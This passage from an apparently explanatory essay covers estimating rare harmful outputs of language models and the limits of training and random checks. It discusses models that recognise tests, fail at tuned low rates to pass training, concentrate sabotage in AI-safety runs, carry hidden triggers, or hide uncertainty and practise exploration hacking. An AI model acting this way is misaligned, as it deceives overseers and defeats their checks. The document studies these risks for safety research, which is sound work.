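The classifier relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or requests to create a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. High recognition rates don't prove that a model behaves differently in tests. But in the tests for scheming and reward hacking, monitors that read the model's reasoning more often judged that thoughts about being tested had affected its decisions than they did in replayed conversations.

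### Rare answers to the same prompt

One harmless answer doesn't show that a prompt is safe, because language models choose their words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

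Judging errors could explain part of such an increase. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one in a set of 10,000.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every logged prompt would also be very expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, the idea behind reweighting training examples under covariate shift. They make an unsafe version of the model, sample k answers xᵢ from it, and estimate the original model's probability of a harmful answer as

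(1/k)·Σ h(xᵢ)·p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here h is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the answer's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the unsafe version.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the unsafe version gives one 20% of the time. Harmful answers are then 2,000 times as common in a sample from the unsafe version, so each counts for 1/2,000 on average. About 100 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, which gives an estimate of 100/(2,000 × 500), or one in 10,000. If the 500 answers came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

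In experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The reduction is smaller than this example suggests because the ratio p/q varies between answers, so a few answers can make up most of the total.

Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by shifting the model's activations in the direction that separates harmful from harmless examples. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators seldom have for commercial models. The unsafe version must also produce the same kinds of harm as the original. If it almost never gives one kind of harmful answer that the original sometimes gives, the estimate will usually be too low.

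They also found that innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A low estimate for one logged prompt therefore doesn't show that the same request is safe when worded differently.

### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

Once developers know these probabilities for a small set of prompts, they can try to predict the highest one in a larger set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt produces a certain behaviour its elicitation probability, p. They convert it to a score,

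ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line:

ln(share of prompts above ψ) = aψ + b.

The form of this line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the top score by a fixed amount, and so multiplies −ln p by a fixed factor.

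Suppose a developer has tested 1,000 prompts. The highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000, and the tenth highest is one in a million. From the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1%, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third, the probabilities are as follows:

| Rarity of the prompt | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
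| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 6.5% | forecast |

No tested prompt looked very dangerous, but the developer should expect the worst prompt in a million to cause the behaviour about one time in 15. The forecast is sensitive to chance. If the highest measured probability had been one in 1,000, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would have been 18% instead of 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores rather than two, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

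The method was tested on prompts that asked Claude models for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, that share was 72%. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

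Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes little compute but misses the same instructions worded differently. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a keyword that indicated such instructions, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

Total risk can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause a failure. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this total risk.

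The method assumes that the tested and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. They also checked forecasts only for prompt sets up to about a thousand times the size of the tested set.

The forecast also relies on a more basic assumption, that the straight line continues beyond the data. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions whenever a prompt contains a secret password, and the password has no effect on its other answers. If no tested prompt contains the password, the ten highest scores, and therefore the forecast, will be the same whether or not the password exists.

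### Estimating one chance in a billion

Another approach starts from an exact description of how inputs are generated, for example by drawing each token independently from a list of frequencies. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) use such descriptions to estimate how often a small language model, with one to four layers, ranks a particular token as the most likely to come next. The true probabilities range from one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

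One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the token, samples similar inputs more often, and uses weights to correct for the oversampling. A log of deployment inputs is not enough for these methods, because the weights depend on each input's exact probability under the original distribution, which nobody can calculate for real messages.

The other group extrapolates from the model's internal activations. One variant, quadratic logit decomposition, records the activations for a set of inputs and splits each into a part in the direction that favours the target token and a part containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 10,000 inputs into 100 million artificial cases. Combining them this way is valid only if the two parts are independent.

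*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found weaknesses in both groups. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. The decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because it assumes the parts are independent and they are not.

The proposed method breaks one very rare event into several more common ones. It starts with many internal states, keeps those closest to producing the rare token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the states pass each of nine rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, reached without sampling a billion inputs. The copies come from a fitted model of typical activations, so any error in that model affects the estimate.

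Which method is best depends on the cost of each kind of error. Wu and Hilton used a measure that can be written as

r − ln r − 1,

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and an estimate of zero scores infinity. On such a measure, the decomposition can win because it errs on the high side. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method did better on the models with one and four layers and about as well on the one with two.

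The methods that use activations need only a sample of inputs, which a log could provide. But these experiments define a failure as a single token, and most harmful behaviour, such as bad medical advice, can take many forms. The UK's AI Security Institute still lists the problem as open in *Probabilistic Methods*, and asks whether researchers could use a model's own knowledge to construct situations where it would behave badly. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, argues that methods that look inside the model are more promising than those that only observe its answers, since a model might behave normally until it detects a particular future year.

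### Old logs and missing conversations

Every method that relies on a log misses what the log leaves out. Usage can also change quickly after the log is collected. In the OpenAI study, misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next, though updates to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations to reduce this kind of error. But even last week's log won't show how people will use a new ability, such as booking flights.

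Privacy rules and technical limits leave other gaps in the log. The OpenAI study included only users who allowed the company to use their data for improving its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files. If a model fails only when it reads an attached contract, this log can't reveal the failure, however many conversations it contains.

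Outside evaluators usually have no access to private logs, but they can use WildChat, which OpenAI describes as a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each of three newer models. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent logs. They were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing. These comparisons used only OpenAI models, and WildChat's users were talking to older versions of ChatGPT, so the dataset may be less useful for other companies' models.

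### Agents that leave the recorded path

Replay is harder for agents, because an agent's own actions affect what it sees next. Suppose an old coding agent hit an error and asked the user for help, while its successor tries to delete the faulty file. The log contains the user's reply, but not the result of the deletion.

Such differences add up over a long task. If the new agent chooses the same action as the old one 99% of the time, it has a 37% chance of still being on the recorded path after 100 actions and a 5% chance after 300. Williams and colleagues note that a typical task can involve hundreds of calls to outside tools.

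In ordinary chats, the researchers replayed only the next reply, and early experiments with replaying several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. For agents, they couldn't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it might cause the harm they wanted to predict. Instead, they had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent.

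The simulator had the original record, a copy of the code from the same date, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. To test its realism, GPT-5.4 tried to tell the real ending of a task from a simulated one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

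This is good evidence that typical simulated tasks look real, but a rare failure may depend on an unusual response that the simulator would never produce. For example, an agent might cause serious damage only when a server reports that a backup succeeded when none took place. Read-only access can show the server's current state, but not how the server would respond after the agent changed something.

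## Does training on the deployment distribution make severe failures unlikely?

Training on labelled deployment inputs makes common failures unlikely, but a severe failure can remain if it is too rare to appear among the labelled examples. The risk depends on how much harm a single mistake can do and whether the model can influence which inputs it gets wrong.

### Labelling a random sample of the questions

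Suppose a ministry has a record of past forecasting questions with their outcomes and wants answers to 110,000 questions about the coming years. It could train a network on the past questions and apply it to the new ones, but the answers would depend on how the network happens to generalise. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano treats this as a safety problem in *Learning the prior* (2020) and proposes an alternative. People study the record and forecast a random sample of the new questions, say 10,000. The ministry then trains a network to predict these forecasts and uses it to answer the other 100,000.

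The developer draws the training sample from the unlabelled questions, so the questions in training and in use differ only by chance. The human forecasters who label the sample have to generalise from the past to the future, while the network only has to predict what they would say. Everything the network learns about the answers comes from their forecasts, so if the forecasters share a mistaken assumption, the network will learn that too.

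If the record contains billions of examples, nobody can study it all. Christiano suggests giving the forecasters a summary, Z, with a few pages of trends and background assumptions. The developer chooses the Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the summary, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability they would give to the actual outcome y of a past question x if they took Z as true. Suppose people find one summary 10% plausible and would use it to give each of 100 past outcomes a probability of 60%. They find another only 1% plausible, but it would raise those probabilities to 70%. The totals are −53.4 and −40.3, so the second summary wins.

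To compete with an ordinary network, Z may have to contain everything that network would learn. Christiano later wrote that Z might need to be about as large as the network's weights, and that this seemed really hard. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that people could then work with only small pieces of Z at a time.

### A failure rate of one in 10N

In the discussion of Christiano's post, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that a model could still cause a catastrophe. Suppose it trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. Even if it can't tell training from use, it could give a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. The chance of at least one such answer is

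1 − (1 − 1/(10N))^N ≈ 10% in training, and 1 − (1 − 1/(10N))^(10N) ≈ 63% in use.

The model therefore has a 57% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer and then giving at least one in use. If the rate of catastrophic answers were about one in 4N, this chance would be 71%. If the model answered 1,000 times as many questions as people had labelled, the chance could be as high as 99%, depending on the rate.

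The model would need to keep its failure rate low enough to pass training but high enough to matter in use. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that frontier models can follow instructions to act at surprisingly low rates, though less reliably without an outside source of randomness. Because the models were instructed to do this, the result is evidence that they could carry out such a policy but doesn't show whether they would adopt one themselves.

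Training would also do little to remove the flaw. If training maximizes the probability of the human answers, moving a probability of 1/(10N) to a catastrophic answer adds about 1/(10N) to the network's loss on each question, or about 0.1 over all N questions.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a reason why such small costs matter. In its theory, learning can prefer a flawed policy to the best one if the flawed policy is simpler by more than

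(n/log n)·δG,

where n is the amount of training data and δG is the average reward that the flaw costs. With a million examples, a flaw that costs 0.001 on average must make the policy simpler by about 72 units on the theory's scale, while one that costs a millionth must make it simpler by only 0.07. The argument treats ordinary training as analogous to Bayesian learning, so it is a warning rather than a prediction about any particular network.

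### Why Christiano still values the bound

Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that his own proposal only bounds average quality, and that developers need another way to deal with failures too rare to appear in training. He still considered the proposal progress, because without it a developer may not even get good behaviour on average. The developer would also be unable to tell whether a given answer is good or bad, which would make it pointless to search for rare failures.

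One way to search is adversarial training, in which people or programs look for inputs that make a model fail, and the developer then trains the model on those inputs. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. In their experiment, a classifier had to filter out text completions that involved injuries, and people used a tool to find cases the classifier missed.

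The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* cautions that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. Drawing training and deployment inputs from the same pool doesn't solve this. In reply to a reader's question, Christiano said that an image classifier trained by his method would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered to cause errors.

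### Can a model tell training from use?

Kokotajlo's objection assumes that the model can't tell training from use. If it can, it could behave perfectly in training and fail only in use, rather than fail at random.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, agreed with Kokotajlo and argued that training and use are never fully alike. A random split makes the questions similar, but people still use one group for training and the other for real decisions, usually later. Christiano had earlier described a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Developers don't have the factors, so they can't test the model by showing them to it. For similar reasons, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* warns that if developers simply make acceptable behaviour part of the training objective, they get an average-case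 guarantee that holds only without distribution shift.

Hubinger thought the real strength of Christiano's proposal was that people could check any answer, since someone with access to Z could work it out independently. If the developer checks randomly chosen answers during use, the checks measure the model's average behaviour in use, even if the model behaved differently in training.

Rohin Shah, who also works on alignment, replied that this is the same as drawing an ordinary validation sample from the deployment data. It has the same weakness, because a model that could predict which answers people will check could behave well only on those. The two largely agreed that safety depends on the checked answers being representative of the unchecked ones. Similarity between training and use mainly affects how well the model performs.

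Random checks like these reveal common failures but can easily miss rare ones. If people check a random 1% of the ministry's answers, a single catastrophic answer has a 1% chance of being among them. Even then, the check prevents harm only if the ministry waits for the result before acting. Hubinger acknowledged that random checks give average-case guarantees, not worst-case ones.

GPT-5.2's classifications of replayed and real conversations suggest that test inputs can closely resemble real use. That makes it harder for a model to recognise a test from its content, but it doesn't rule out a trigger that appears only after release.

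### Continual training when mistakes are cheap

In a 2021 essay on low-stakes alignment, Christiano considered settings where no small group of decisions matters much. For example, when a new style of advertising appears, a spam filter makes mistakes until people label some of the incoming messages and the developer retrains the filter on those labels. Nobody has to anticipate the new style, because a few misfiled advertisements do little harm.

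Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give the formal version. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the delay before retraining, measured in decisions, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the system's total loss compared with an aligned system would be at most on the order of

ρ·k·√T.

If a wrong decision costs at most £1 and retraining takes effect after 100 decisions, the bound for a million decisions is about £100,000, ignoring constant factors, or 10p per decision. For 100 million decisions, it falls to 1p per decision. But if one decision could cost £1 billion, the bound for a million decisions would be £100 trillion, which is too large to offer any reassurance.

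The standard proof requires a convex loss, which has no local minima where training could get stuck. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition. Christiano expected a similar bound to hold for them in practice, but had no proof.

Some newer bounds on online training are much stronger. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves one for online reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model repeatedly generates responses, people compare them, and the developer updates the model. The total expected loss stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. However, this result applies to a rule that always picks the response the system currently rates best, and doesn't cover the randomised responses the system generates to collect feedback, which could include the harmful one.

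Low stakes also don't make a system safe if people can't judge its decisions. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. An AI system could still do great damage there if nobody understood where the steps were leading. Continual training would not correct the system, because people would keep approving each step.

### When errors are not random

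Buhl and colleagues apply the low-stakes argument to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The company trains the agent using debates in which two AI systems argue about whether its answers and actions are correct, and a model that imitates human judges decides who wins. Training continues while the agent is in use, and the company uses a paper only if it passes several separate debates.

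If all of this works, the agent makes errors in at most a small share, ε, of its actions. Nobody knows which errors the judges miss, so Buhl and colleagues assume each one does as much harm as possible. They argue that sabotaging a paper would take more bad actions than the agent could get away with in one run.

Suppose each run has 1,000 actions, sabotage requires five bad actions, and 0.1% of actions are bad. If the bad actions fall at random, about four in 1,000 runs contain enough for sabotage. But the same error rate allows 1,000 bad actions across those 1,000 runs, so a model that chose where to make them could put five in each of 200 runs. It could do this without communicating between runs if, for example, a fifth of the runs concerned AI safety and it made errors only in those.

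UK AISI points out in its alignment research agenda that standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed, whereas in the worst case for safety an advanced model controls where they fall. An argument that severe failures are unlikely therefore needs to limit the errors within every run, not only the average over all runs. More online training won't remove errors that the judges miss, because the model receives full reward for them.

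These remaining errors add a second term of order ρ·ε·T to the bound on total loss. The first term's contribution per decision shrinks as the system keeps running, but the second's doesn't.

Buhl and colleagues say their argument isn't strong with current techniques. One major gap is that nobody yet has a reliable way to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain good strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. The argument also fails in high-stakes settings, where a few errors are enough to cause a disaster and retraining after a mistake comes too late.

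### Proposals for the remaining errors

UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of open research problems, notes that online training gives only an average-case bound, so single errors could still occur. It asks whether developers could train on candidate actions before the model takes any of them.

Suppose a coding agent has to free disk space on an unfamiliar server. It proposes 100 commands, judges assess them, and the developer updates the model before the agent runs anything. If some of the first proposals would delete the only backup, they do no damage because they haven't been run. The state of the server is the unlabelled input, and it leads the agent to propose commands suited to that server. The judges' verdicts are the labels used to correct the agent. If the judges don't realise that a command would delete the backup, assessing 100 candidates won't help. Buhl and colleagues think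 this approach might keep the error rate steady under distribution shift, but would only partly deal with the harm from the remaining errors.

UK AISI also suggests averaging over many outputs, so that no single response is acted on alone. If a model recommends an overdose at random in one answer out of 100, the median of 101 answers will practically never be an overdose. But if it recommends one every time a particular patient comes up, the median will be an overdose too.

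A model could also abstain from difficult questions, as Rejectron does, but in continual training the overseer would then have no answers to those questions to train it on. UK AISI therefore asks for methods that let a model decline while guaranteeing that the overseer still learns as much as possible. Another of its open problems is how to restrict what a system can do when it makes an error. For example, the coding agent could be denied permission to delete backups.

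The institute also hopes to use information inside a model to construct situations where the model would behave maliciously, an approach the institute calls "eliciting bad contexts". A random sample of deployment inputs would rarely include such situations. If the method worked, it would give people better inputs to label, but they would still have to recognise the bad behaviour.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

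In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that distribution shift is inevitable and that agents should detect it and act cautiously. He gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface. If a vase is in the way in a new kitchen, nothing in the training data shows whether breaking it is acceptable. Seeing the vase in advance doesn't tell the robot this either, but it can prompt the robot to ask someone.

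Most learning algorithms with guarantees find out by trying. This is unsafe if the first wrong action does permanent damage. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model this with a chance μₜ of avoiding catastrophe in each round t. The overall chance of avoiding it is the product

μ₁·μ₂·…·μ_T.

If μₜ is always 99.99%, the chance of getting through 10,000 rounds is only 37%. Raising that chance to 95% requires cutting the risk per round to about one in 195,000. In a low-stakes setting, only the average loss per decision has to shrink, but here, as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains, the agent's total loss compared with a human mentor has to shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

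Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking a mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is learnable in the standard online model, an agent can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. The agent uses the unlabelled input to check whether its situation is unlike the ones it has asked about before. If so, it asks the mentor, whose answer provides the label. Plaut notes that the algorithm has to measure the similarity between situations perfectly, which is unrealistic.

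Plaut and colleagues let an agent hand control to a mentor in CoinRun, the game where agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of finding the coin. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than handing over control in randomly chosen levels. One of the two best methods was to ask for help at random moments, which gives a stuck agent more chances to ask. This works only because going to the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm. If it killed the agent, help would often come too late.

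In another test, 12 language models carried out 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers. Prompts that told them to quit if they couldn't rule out harm raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The test didn't include a prompt that mentioned safety but not quitting, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the option to quit.

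Plaut acknowledges that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He therefore proposes using the method during training rather than to catch such an agent after release. The aim is to produce an agent that is unsure of its true objective, which would give it a reason to ask.
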